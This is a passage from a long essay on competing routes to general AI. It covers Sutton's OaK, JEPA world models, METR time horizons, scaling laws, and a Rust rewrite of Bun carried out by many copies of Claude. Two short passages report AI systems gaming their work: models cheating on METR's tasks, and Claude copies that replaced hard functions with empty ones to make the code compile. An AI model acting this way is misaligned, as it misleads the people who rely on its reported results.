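4. It learns a model of the option: where it ends up after shaking the rattle, and what reward it collects on the way.
5. It plans with that model, treating "shake the rattle" as a single step.

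The results can feed new features, so the agent could in principle go on to ever more abstract ones.

The second step needs care, because an agent can set itself useless subtasks. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes subtasks that keep the agent's ordinary rewards in view. Leaving out discounting, the agent tries to maximise

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ + V(sₖ) + b·x(sₖ)

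where sₖ is the state in which the option stops, V is its estimated value, x is the strength of the chosen feature there and b is a bonus for attaining it. Suppose the feature is being in a doorway, which has a value of 2, and the bonus is 5. A direct path crosses four patches of mud that cost 1 each, for a total of 3. A longer dry path costs nothing and totals 7. An agent rewarded only for reaching the doorway quickly would learn the muddy route, and any plan that used this option would inherit the cost.

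OaK also changes the basic learning rule. The gradient descent formula given earlier has one step size, η, for the whole network. OaK has one for each weight:

θᵢ ← θᵢ − ηᵢ ∂L/∂θᵢ

Common training methods already rescale each weight's step according to recent gradients. Sutton wants the network to *learn* the step sizes, so that weights holding settled knowledge barely move when a new example arrives. He says that this, together with regularly introducing new random units, would prevent catastrophic forgetting. Javed thinks the method would also work for LLMs if developers trained a new one with it from the start. If he is right, OaK's most important ingredient might improve the systems that Sutton wants to replace.

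So far OaK is mostly a plan. The 2022 work demonstrated the steps after feature construction one at a time in a small grid of four rooms, but the full design needs them to run together. In a May 2026 lecture at MIT, Sutton said he couldn't show large-scale examples because reliable continual learning doesn't exist yet (*Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, The Tech, 2026). According to galtay, a blogger who summarised an earlier version of the talk, Sutton marked some components as having many ideas but no specific proposal.

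Even so, Sutton can imagine the core of an AGI fitting into about five pages of code. That resembles Byrnes's "simple(ish) core", but Byrnes starts from what human societies can do and looks for the core in the cortex, while Sutton thinks that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. OaK copies the brain's lifelong learning, its learning from prediction errors and the way young animals play. It leaves out the anatomy of the cortex and most innate knowledge, and gives imitation no special role.

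The omission of imitation is hard to defend. Patel raised the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of Arctic seal hunting, which involves so many steps, from making bait to preparing the meat safely, that no individual could work them all out. People learn it by copying their elders. Sutton accepted this but called it a small thing on top of trial and error. Imitation may be a small share of everything a brain learns, but trial and error has not been enough for squirrels to develop advanced technology.

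In July 2026 Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab. Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton described current deep learning as "weak and inefficient" and in need of fundamentally new ideas. The founders hope to run a continually learning network of a trillion weights on 20 watts within five to ten years. Javed concedes that this is impossible with current memory chips. Sutton's estimate assumes that efficiency doubles every 18 months, which would increase it about 100-fold in ten years but only about 10-fold in five.

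### Ineffable Intelligence and learning without human data

A year earlier, Sutton had sounded more satisfied with existing methods. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) wrote that current technology, with suitable algorithms, was already a strong enough foundation for superhuman agents. Silver, once Sutton's doctoral student, led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind. Their essay describes agents that learn over months or years, use sensors and machines as well as text, and plan by predicting the effects of their actions.

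Silver and Sutton also want rewards to be "grounded", meaning that they come from what an action led to. For example, someone who eats the cake can reward a better recipe that a human rater would reject after only reading it. To keep such agents useful, they suggest a second network that turns a user's request into a mixture of measurable signals, such as heart rate and sleep for "improve my fitness", and adjusts the mixture when the user is dissatisfied.

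Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more from its own experience of working with a proof checker.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, intends to do without language models. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* (Huang and Lin), an announcement by two of its investors, describes a "superlearner" that discovers everything from motor skills to scientific breakthroughs with no pretraining or imitation. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the London company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, Europe's largest seed round ever, at a valuation of $5 billion. The British government's Sovereign AI fund is an investor and has offered the company access to the country's largest AI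 supercomputers (Sovereign AI, 2026).

Ineffable has no product yet, so the case for it rests on what its staff built before. The best evidence in its favour is AlphaZero, which learned without human games. Three of the company's new co-founders worked with Silver on AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached the top level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019. AlphaStar is less encouraging because it began by imitating hundreds of thousands of human games. StarCraft allows so many actions that random play rarely finds a good strategy, and the world outside games allows far more. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier RL agents never progressed from simulators to open-ended problems.

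Ineffable's investors say that its agent will learn "in a world built to teach it". Sutton and Javed distrust such worlds, arguing that a simulation is tiny compared with reality and that engineers have to keep repairing it, so human expertise remains the bottleneck. They want an agent to learn its own simulator and correct it from experience.

### JEPA and planning with a world model

LeCun also aims to build a system that learns its own simulator, but he gives rewards a much smaller role. A model that generates video has to predict every pixel, including the ripples on a pond, which nobody can foresee and few people need to. LeCun's design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), instead predicts a compressed description of the scene, which can leave the ripples out.

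During training, a program hides part of a video. A network called the encoder, f, converts the visible part x into a list of numbers, its representation. A second network, the predictor g, then estimates the representation of the hidden part y. The loss is the distance between the estimate and the real thing:

L = ‖ g(f(x), m) − f̄(y) ‖

Here m marks the position of the hidden part, and f̄ is a second copy of the encoder.

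The network can easily get this loss to zero without learning anything useful, by having the encoder output the same numbers for every video and the predictor output those numbers too. Researchers call this collapse. LLMs don't have this problem, because the network can't change the next token in a text to make it easier to predict.

JEPA models commonly avoid collapse by treating the target as fixed. Training adjusts f and g to reduce the loss but doesn't adjust f̄, whose weights slowly track f's through a running average. The encoder therefore can't lower the loss by moving its target towards a constant. This works well in practice, although the formula still allows the constant solution. Other versions add a penalty when representations vary too little across inputs. *LeJEPA*, which Randall Balestriero and LeCun published in 2025, pushes the representations towards an evenly spread cloud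 and doesn't use the second encoder.

Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, is the best-known test on robots. The researchers trained an encoder of up to a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze it and trained a new predictor, with about 300 million weights, on less than 62 hours of robot arm video and records of the arm's movements. This predictor estimates the next representation from the current one and a proposed movement. The robot data included no rewards or task descriptions.

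To plan, the system encodes the current camera image and a photograph of the goal. It samples hundreds of possible movements, predicts the representation each would lead to, and keeps the movements whose predictions are closest to the goal's representation. It then samples new movements near the best ones and repeats this several times before making the best movement and taking a new camera image. Planning each movement took about 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes when the researchers used a model that generates video.

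The researchers tested the system in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data, with ten attempts per task in each laboratory. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place 80% of the time, and did the same with a box 65% of the time. Octo, a model that learns by imitating robot demonstrations, succeeded 15% and 10% of the time. The gap is large even for so few attempts. But the researchers had to supply photographs of the intermediate stages, such as the gripper holding the cup, so a person had already done the part of the planning that takes longest to learn. The system was also sensitive to the camera's position.

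Like the brain, V-JEPA 2 can make abstract predictions and simulate actions before taking them. But it does not keep learning, because its weights are fixed after training, as an LLM's are. Its only objective is to match a photograph. LeCun's broader 2022 blueprint includes a built-in "cost" module that works rather like Byrnes's steering subsystem, and a learned part that predicts future costs, but the robot experiments used neither.

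After leaving Meta, LeCun founded AMI Labs to develop these ideas. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that AMI Labs has raised more than $1 billion without any plans for revenue. The term "world model" also covers products rather different from what LeCun proposes. Google's Genie 3 generates interactive scenes pixel by pixel, which LeCun wants to avoid, and agents can explore each scene for only a few minutes. The head of Odyssey, another world-model company, compared current general-purpose world models to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. World models are meant to escape the limits of human text, but improving them will take far more video of people doing ordinary things, and that video may run short. Some start-ups now pay people to film themselves doing laundry.

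### Do language models already contain world models?

If predicting text produces a good world model, much of the case for JEPA disappears. The best-known evidence that text prediction can do this comes from Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million randomly generated games, written as lists of moves. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, yet only about 0.01% of the network's predicted moves were illegal.

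The researchers then trained small classifiers to read the state of each square from the network's activations, with about 98% accuracy. To test whether the network *uses* this information, they altered the activations to represent a board with one disc flipped, and the network's predictions changed to the moves that would be legal on that board. The network had built a model of the board and was using it, which is hard to reconcile with Sutton's view that predicting what people say involves no model of the world.

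A 2024 study by Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York proposed valid turns nearly every time but lacked a consistent map of the city. Two routes that end at the same junction, with the same destination ahead, should allow the same continuations, but the networks often allowed different ones. The map that the researchers reconstructed from the networks' answers had streets that don't exist, some of them passing over others at impossible angles. Closing 1% of the streets cut one network's accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%.

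The same team also tested Othello networks. One trained on random games passed most of the consistency tests, while one trained on championship games did badly. Random games include strange positions that experts avoid, so a network trained on them can't rely on the habits of good players. Similarly, the New York networks trained on random routes handled detours better than those trained on the shortest routes. This suggests that the quality of the internal model depends heavily on what the training data covers, and that next-token prediction doesn't rule out a good model.

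All of these were small networks trained on a single kind of sequence, so they show what the method can produce rather than what a modern LLM contains. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark showed that a simple formula could recover the approximate latitude and longitude of cities from the activations of Meta's Llama 2 LLMs. People's mental maps are faulty too, and many Americans think Reno is east of San Diego, though it is to the west. But drivers who meet a closed street usually find another way, and LeCun has good reason, given the New York result, to doubt that accurate prediction guarantees this ability.

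### The Thousand Brains Project

Byrnes infers a common algorithm from the repeating structure of the cortex, but doesn't say what the algorithm is. Jeff Hawkins, who founded the research company Numenta, has proposed one. In his theory, each cortical column learns complete models of objects by recording which features it senses at which locations. The columns then vote on what the object is. The Thousand Brains Project, which began at Numenta and is now a separate non-profit organisation, is turning this theory into open-source software called Monty.

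Suppose Monty moves a sensor over a mug. At each point, a module modelled on a column receives a feature, such as a curved edge, and its position. The module compares the sequence of features and movements with every object model it has stored, in every orientation, and updates the evidence for each possibility. A curved rim could belong to a mug or a bowl, so finding a handle ten centimetres away rules out the bowl. Several modules touching different places can identify the object faster by sharing their most likely candidates. Monty stores a new model for each new object without changing the old ones, so it largely avoids catastrophic forgetting.

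In experiments published in 2025, Monty learned 77 household objects in simulation and recognised them and their orientation from new angles, despite noise in its sensors. It used a tiny fraction of the computation that a standard image-recognition network needs.

Monty copies the brain's columns, the constant movement of its senses and its fast learning. It leaves out realistic neurons, and drives and rewards play little part in it so far. The most serious difficulty is extending it from physical objects such as mugs to abstract ideas. Hawkins thinks the brain stores mathematics and politics in the same way as objects, as features at locations in an abstract space, and there is some evidence that brain regions involved in navigation also help to organise concepts. But nobody has shown Monty learning a language or a scientific theory. Its designers also chose the features and the form of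 the object models, and *The Bitter Lesson* warns against doing that.

### Sutskever on generalisation

Sutskever's criticism applies to all deep learning, whatever data it uses. In a November 2025 interview, also with Patel, he said models generalise dramatically worse than people. He described a coding assistant that fixes one bug by introducing a second, then brings back the first when asked to fix the second. He found this hard to reconcile with the models' excellent test scores.

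Sutskever explained it by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models resemble the first but are even more extreme. Like Byrnes, he argues that evolution can't have prepared people for recent inventions such as programming, so people probably have a better way of learning in general. He suggested that emotions may help by acting as a robust value function, which lets people judge early on whether they are on the right track.

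Sutton goes further, claiming that nothing in gradient descent makes a network generalise well. When a network does generalise well, he credits the researchers who kept adjusting it. Experiments with image classifiers count against the strong form of this claim. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that ordinary networks could memorise random labels for a large set of images. The same networks, trained in the same way on the correct labels, did well on images outside the training set. Since they could have memorised the correct labels too, something in the design or the training must have favoured solutions that generalise.

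Sutskever's weaker claim, that people do it better, is more plausible. But his evidence is mostly anecdotal, and coding agents have improved a great deal since he gave it. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, gave the publication Transformer another explanation, that people may be better only at learning things that matter in the human world. If so, their advantage should shrink on tasks such as predicting how a protein folds, where human instincts don't help. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, has published no method or results that would help decide between the two views.

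## The case that language models will reach general intelligence

Many of the people who build LLMs expect the current approach to reach AGI with more computing power and ordinary engineering. Dario Amodei, who runs Claude's developer, Anthropic, told Patel in February 2026 that he was about 90% confident that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His hunch was that it would take one to three. He has held the underlying view since 2017, when he wrote that clever methods matter less than computing power, plenty of good data, long training and an objective that keeps rewarding improvement. The case combines four arguments, about scale, reinforcement learning, substitutes for human-style learning, and the automation of AI research.

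### More computing still brings improvement

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their losses:

L = 1.69 + 406 / N⁰·³⁴ + 411 / D⁰·²⁸

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 would remain however large the model became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the avoidable part of the loss, and they add up to about 0.25 for a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Multiplying both N and D by ten takes roughly a hundred times as much computing and halves that sum to about 0.12. Other researchers later corrected the constants, which makes the gains slightly larger.

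These reductions in loss are small but predictable, and they have come with large gains in ability. The bigger problem is that D has to keep growing. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's larger V4 model trained on about a ninth of that, so a tenfold increase would use it up.

Developers now spend so much on reinforcement learning partly because it needs tasks rather than text. Amodei says that, as with pretraining, scores rise steadily with the logarithm of training time.

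### Longer and longer tasks

Loss is hard to interpret, so forecasters mostly argue about the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines a task's length as the time a skilled person takes to complete it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt the tasks, nearly all of which involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each AI agent then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a logistic curve, which one can write as:

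P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the results for several models:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
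| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

For Mythos Preview, the two horizons imply that b is about 0.8. The curve then predicts a success rate of 91% on one-hour tasks and 34% on 40-hour tasks. Predicted success reaches 99% only for tasks of about three and a half minutes or less, although METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

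From 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. It has grown faster since then, though not always as fast as people expected. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated a doubling time of around 135 days for 2025. He had seen reasonable arguments that much more RL would bring an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours.

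Forecasts then started to underestimate progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 came out within weeks. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered her forecasts for software much too conservative.

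*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), which METR released in November, reports results from a new set of tasks, including much longer ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a forecast from earlier in the year, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizeable share of computing budgets, but there is no sign of a slowdown yet.

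The individual figures are much less certain than the trend. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's previous set take a person 16 hours or more, and most of the human times in the new set are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the older analysis and found that systematic errors in the human times could shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

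Cheating by models makes time horizons harder to measure. METR estimated a horizon of about 11 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, so it endorsed neither estimate.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, length makes almost no difference to how hard a task is for AI systems. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed 30 minutes by early 2025, and the length of task they can complete has kept growing at the same pace since, so the recent growth is better evidence than the earlier growth.

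### Reinforcement learning as a search for ways of thinking

A model that only imitated people might be limited to the kinds of reasoning that people write down. RLVR rewards any chain of thought that leads to a correct answer, including one that no human would have used.

A reader put an ambitious version of this argument to Byrnes. A network predicts each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a fairly short procedure per token. A long chain of thought joins thousands of these procedures together, using the text so far as working memory, and RL strengthens the combinations that work. Evolution produced the brain by trial and error, so trial and error in RL might also find whatever procedures the brain uses.

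Byrnes replied that researchers had designed every large-scale learning algorithm in AI, from the earliest networks to the transformer, and had left at most a few settings to blind search. The reader agreed but thought LLMs with RL were a far more powerful search than any earlier one, since they had found ways to solve olympiad-level mathematics problems.

But RLVR can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, about one in 63 batches of sixteen attempts contains a success. In April 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the originals solved more problems when both had hundreds of attempts. A month later Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for longer and on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the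 starting model had failed every time.

Yue's result therefore doesn't describe a fixed limit, and the systems that proved long-standing mathematical conjectures in 2026 have plainly gone beyond the answers in their training text. But solving problems better doesn't necessarily mean *learning* better. RLVR improves what a model does inside its context window, but the weights still don't change once training ends, whereas evolution changed how brains store experience.

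### Knowledge, copies and notes

The third argument is that LLMs may not need to learn as people do. A newly qualified lawyer spends years learning the cases, but an LLM has read most of them before it starts. It can also take in a million tokens at once, or about 750,000 words, which a person would need some 50 hours to read. If the work is too large for one copy, hundreds can share it, and each can leave notes for the next.

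Developers can train models to write better notes. They give a model one task, let it write notes, give it a second task along with those notes, and reward it for success on both. A customer's private information can then stay in the note files rather than in the weights, so the developer doesn't have to train on it.

The best-documented large project of this kind is the conversion of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he did it in 11 days in May 2026 with up to 64 copies of Claude at a time. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to convert it. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he has an interest in the result, but Willison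 (2026), an independent programmer, found evidence that his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, was already running on the Rust version of Bun.

The copies of Claude used written notes for much of what a human team would remember. Sumner and Claude first spent about three hours discussing how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote up the conclusions as a guide. Other copies made a table showing how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, the copies translated all 1,448. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others checked it for mistakes, seeing the changes but not the writer's reasoning. The first complete draft produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which the copies divided among themselves. They then worked through the failing tests until the whole suite, with over a million individual checks, passed on every platform.

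Sumner still made the main decisions. He chose Rust, decided to convert everything at once, and insisted on a close translation rather than a new design. He also watched the process for most of the 11 days and changed the instructions when it went wrong. Two minutes into the main run, copies of the model began to interfere with one another's files. Later, when he asked them to get all the code to compile, they replaced some difficult functions with empty ones. Before merging the code, he checked that the tests were really running. The new version still introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed.

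The project is impressive evidence for the substitution argument, but the task suited language models unusually well. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do, and the tests showed whether it did, whereas a company founder has no old version to copy. Most of the work also split into small pieces. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so Bun doesn't imply a time horizon of three working years.

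### Automating AI research

AI research may require less new learning than most other ambitious work. The pretraining text already contains the methods and much of the code. New findings usually fit in a context window, and the next model can absorb them in training. Many results are also easy to check by seeing whether the loss went down. On this argument, LLMs could take over improving LLMs even if they couldn't master an entirely unfamiliar field, and the improved models might then overcome the remaining limits.

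OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

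*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

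This is the strongest sign so far that the loop has started, but outsiders can't examine it properly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. The measured speed-up also relies on a combined index of benchmark scores, so it mainly reflects progress on tasks that are easy to grade.

### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

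All four arguments are strongest where a program can check the answer. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share the graph to suggest that AI may soon replace a large part of the knowledge workforce. That conclusion follows only if success on METR's tasks carries over to work that a program can't check.

There is some reason to doubt it. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. It found no comparable acceleration on a fourth, which tested models without external tools in an area that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when people judge their work as a whole. But it has also found similar exponential growth in other fields, starting from different levels.

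In its November update, METR tested models' judgement directly by asking them to design evaluations that its researchers could use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the best recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, reached "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This suggests that judgement is improving, but METR has too few tasks of this kind to say how fast.

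OpenAI published figures from its own research staff in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They completed 79% of jobs checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding jobs on the software that runs trained models. On METR's older set of tasks, the curve for Mythos Preview, a model from April, gives a success rate of about 80% at a task length of three hours.

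Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is far larger at higher reliability. He calculates that extrapolations from METR's results give 80% horizons 33 times longer than the roughly 16 minutes OpenAI observes on real work, and 41 times longer than Google's figure of about 9 minutes.

Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, while an employee who knows the code needs much less time for the same job. In one comparison, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. A correction of that size would reduce Naam's ratios to between 2 and 8. Naam also compares real work with extrapolated rather than measured horizons, and some of the tasks that employees hand over may be impossible.

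Even after these corrections, agents seem to do worse on real research than on benchmarks. The tasks in OpenAI's data are also short and come from people who already know what they want. Progress on checkable work clearly carries over somewhat, since agents now do a good share of the labs' daily work. Nobody has shown that it carries over to choosing what to work on for a year, which is closer to what Byrnes means by general intelligence.

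### Positions in between

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50% chance that AGI needs one or two more major ideas. He has said that current systems lack continual learning, long-term planning and sufficient consistency, among other things. Progress could still be rapid, because several large laboratories are already working on all three.

Others think occasional retraining would be enough. Every few months, a developer could collect a model's successful work, remove private material, and train the next version on it. The system might take months to learn a client's habits, which a human accountant learns within days, but every copy would then have the new skill. This scheme works best for knowledge that many customers share, and badly for a single company's secrets, which the company may refuse to hand over, or for a project that needs the new skill next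 week.

In a third view, an LLM becomes one component of a larger mind. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) is a simple example. An LLM proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores them, and a search procedure keeps the best versions for the LLM to improve again. A more general system might add a long-term memory and a separate module for judging plans. The dispute would then be partly about definitions. If a system like AlphaEvolve passed Byrnes's company test, that would count against him, but if the added component were a new learning algorithm that supplied most of the understanding, he could fairly claim to have been right.

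Surveys show that researchers were sceptical of scale alone, at least until recently. In a March 2025 report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. That group probably includes many people who, like Hassabis, think LLMs might need only an idea or two more, as well as people who would replace LLMs altogether. A larger survey from late 2023, by Katja Grace and colleagues, asked 2,778 researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. Both surveys came before the longest METR horizons, the Bun conversion and the mathematical proofs of 2026, so they are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

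## Can a model with fixed weights learn something deep from its context?

Part of the case for LLMs is that notes and a long context window can substitute for much of what changing synapses do in a brain. Amodei has suggested that longer windows alone might be enough. Byrnes argued in March 2026 that they can't be, because a model that learns by imitating people doesn't acquire their ability to keep learning, however much evidence of people learning its training text contains.

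Byrnes uses "continual learning" to mean the ability to start with almost no knowledge and become expert, build new understanding on old, and work out things that nobody has taught the learner. This involves more than remembering a user's preferences. His examples are AlphaZero, the human brain, and the deep Q-network, a 2013 DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games from the images on the screen. He imagines sealing a data centre full of human geniuses for a century, and expects whole new sciences to come out. He thinks LLMs with fixed weights could at most match what the geniuses would do in a minute or so, because people can't learn much in a minute either.

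### Copying a learner

His argument has four premises:

1. A continual learner changes its weights, and each change builds on the results of earlier ones.
2. An imitator's weights change only during training. Afterwards it has to reproduce the other system's learning in its activations.
3. Training can only find behaviour that the imitator's design allows. For an LLM, that is whatever a transformer can compute by passing its context through its layers.
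4. No practical transformer can work out where millions of steps of a different learning algorithm lead without carrying out those steps.

If these are all true, an imitator can copy what a learner does at any stage that appears in the imitator's training data, but it can't keep learning from there. That would require running the learner's own algorithm, which would no longer be imitation.

Byrnes illustrates this with the Atari game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. For each possible action a on screen s, the deep Q-network estimates the reward still to come, Q(s, a). It uses a form of temporal-difference learning, which moves that estimate towards a target:

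r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here max picks out the best action on the next screen. Suppose the network estimates the value of moving left at 0.4. The program moves left and receives no reward, and the network then estimates the value of the best next action at 0.8. With γ at 0.99 the target is 0.79, so the program adjusts the weights to raise the estimate for moving left. Over a million such updates, play improves from random to skilled. A later version learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall and let the ball bounce around behind it.

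Suppose someone trains a transformer to predict the network's moves over a million updates, then freezes the transformer's weights and lets it play. If the training data ends before the network finds the tunnel, the network would still find it with more practice. Byrnes expects that the transformer never would, even with a context window that held ten million more moves.

The 2013 Q-network has four layers of weights, so an update takes about eight layers of calculation in sequence, four forwards and four backwards, and a million updates take about eight million. A transformer with 34 layers performs 34 in sequence per move. It makes many moves, but only the action it chose passes from the top of the transformer back to the bottom for the next move. With four possible actions, that is two bits, plus whatever the action does to the screen. By contrast, each Q-network update can adjust all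 of the network's roughly 680,000 weights.

Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator could reproduce the deep Q-network's learning. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every possible computer program, would eventually settle on the network itself, including its learning rule. But no real computer can run Solomonoff induction, so LLMs can't use this method.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because an imitator only has to reach the same result and needn't repeat every update. In 2022 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed how activations can imitate changes to weights. Suppose the context contains two examples of the rule y = 2x, namely (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the learner has to find the multiplier w, starting from zero. Gradient descent repeats this step:

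w ← w + η Σ (yᵢ − w xᵢ) xᵢ

With η at 0.1, gradient descent moves w to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, halving its distance from the right answer, 2, at each step. Von Oswald's team found that one layer of a simplified transformer can carry out one such step without changing any of its own weights. After 34 layers, w would be within about a ten-billionth of 2. With η at 0.2, a single step would bring w to exactly 2.

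The number of layers limits how many steps a model can take, but how many a task needs depends on the method. Nobody knows the minimum number of steps for Breakout. Byrnes's view that there is no practical shortcut is a judgement, though a reasonable one for tasks where a learner has to play well before it can see what good play leads to.

### What a layer can pass on

Each layer of a transformer can use information from earlier tokens, but only what the lower layers computed about them. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, a small LLM trained on text from before 1900, has 34 layers. If layer 30 computes something at one token, only layers 31 to 34 can use the result at later tokens.

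The model has to output the result as tokens to get it back to layer 1. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits. The activations for one token in one layer take up about 35,000 bits at 16 bits per number, some 2,000 times as much.

That ratio exaggerates the problem. Many of the 35,000 bits are probably redundant, and an explanation can run to thousands of tokens. People also teach one another whole sciences in writing. But the reader of a physics textbook usually already knows the mathematics in it, and Byrnes's main thought experiment concerns a reader who doesn't.

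### A model that has never seen linear algebra

Imagine that a developer removes all linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training text. The developer then puts several linear algebra textbooks in the context window and asks hard questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail.

He points out that the concepts of linear algebra depend on one another. A sentence about eigenvectors means nothing to someone who doesn't know what a matrix is, and the model has only one pass through its layers to get from unfamiliar words to a useful next token. The next pass uses the same weights, so it starts with no better grasp of the concepts, and anything the model has written in the meantime is more text that it doesn't understand.

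A human student with the same books and a notepad might need weeks or months. Her synapses change as she studies, so a sentence that baffled her at first makes sense later, and so do her notes. If she could send those notes back to herself on the first day, they would hardly help, because she would have one more textbook to study. Byrnes thinks that even the working notes of Arthur Cayley, who helped invent matrix algebra in the 19th century, wouldn't be enough for the model.

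How convincing this is depends on how many layers a model needs to form a new concept from a definition, which nobody has measured. A short route to eigenvectors goes through vectors, linear combinations, linear maps, matrices and matrix multiplication. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so it could form 25 concepts in a row if each took five layers, but only three if each took forty.

Byrnes also offers indirect evidence. Developers spend billions of dollars on pretraining data, some people doing very original work say that LLMs drift back to familiar ideas, and LLMs are more likely to fail in unusual private codebases with many interacting parts. One would expect all this whether LLMs can understand things only through their weights or also, but less well, through their context.

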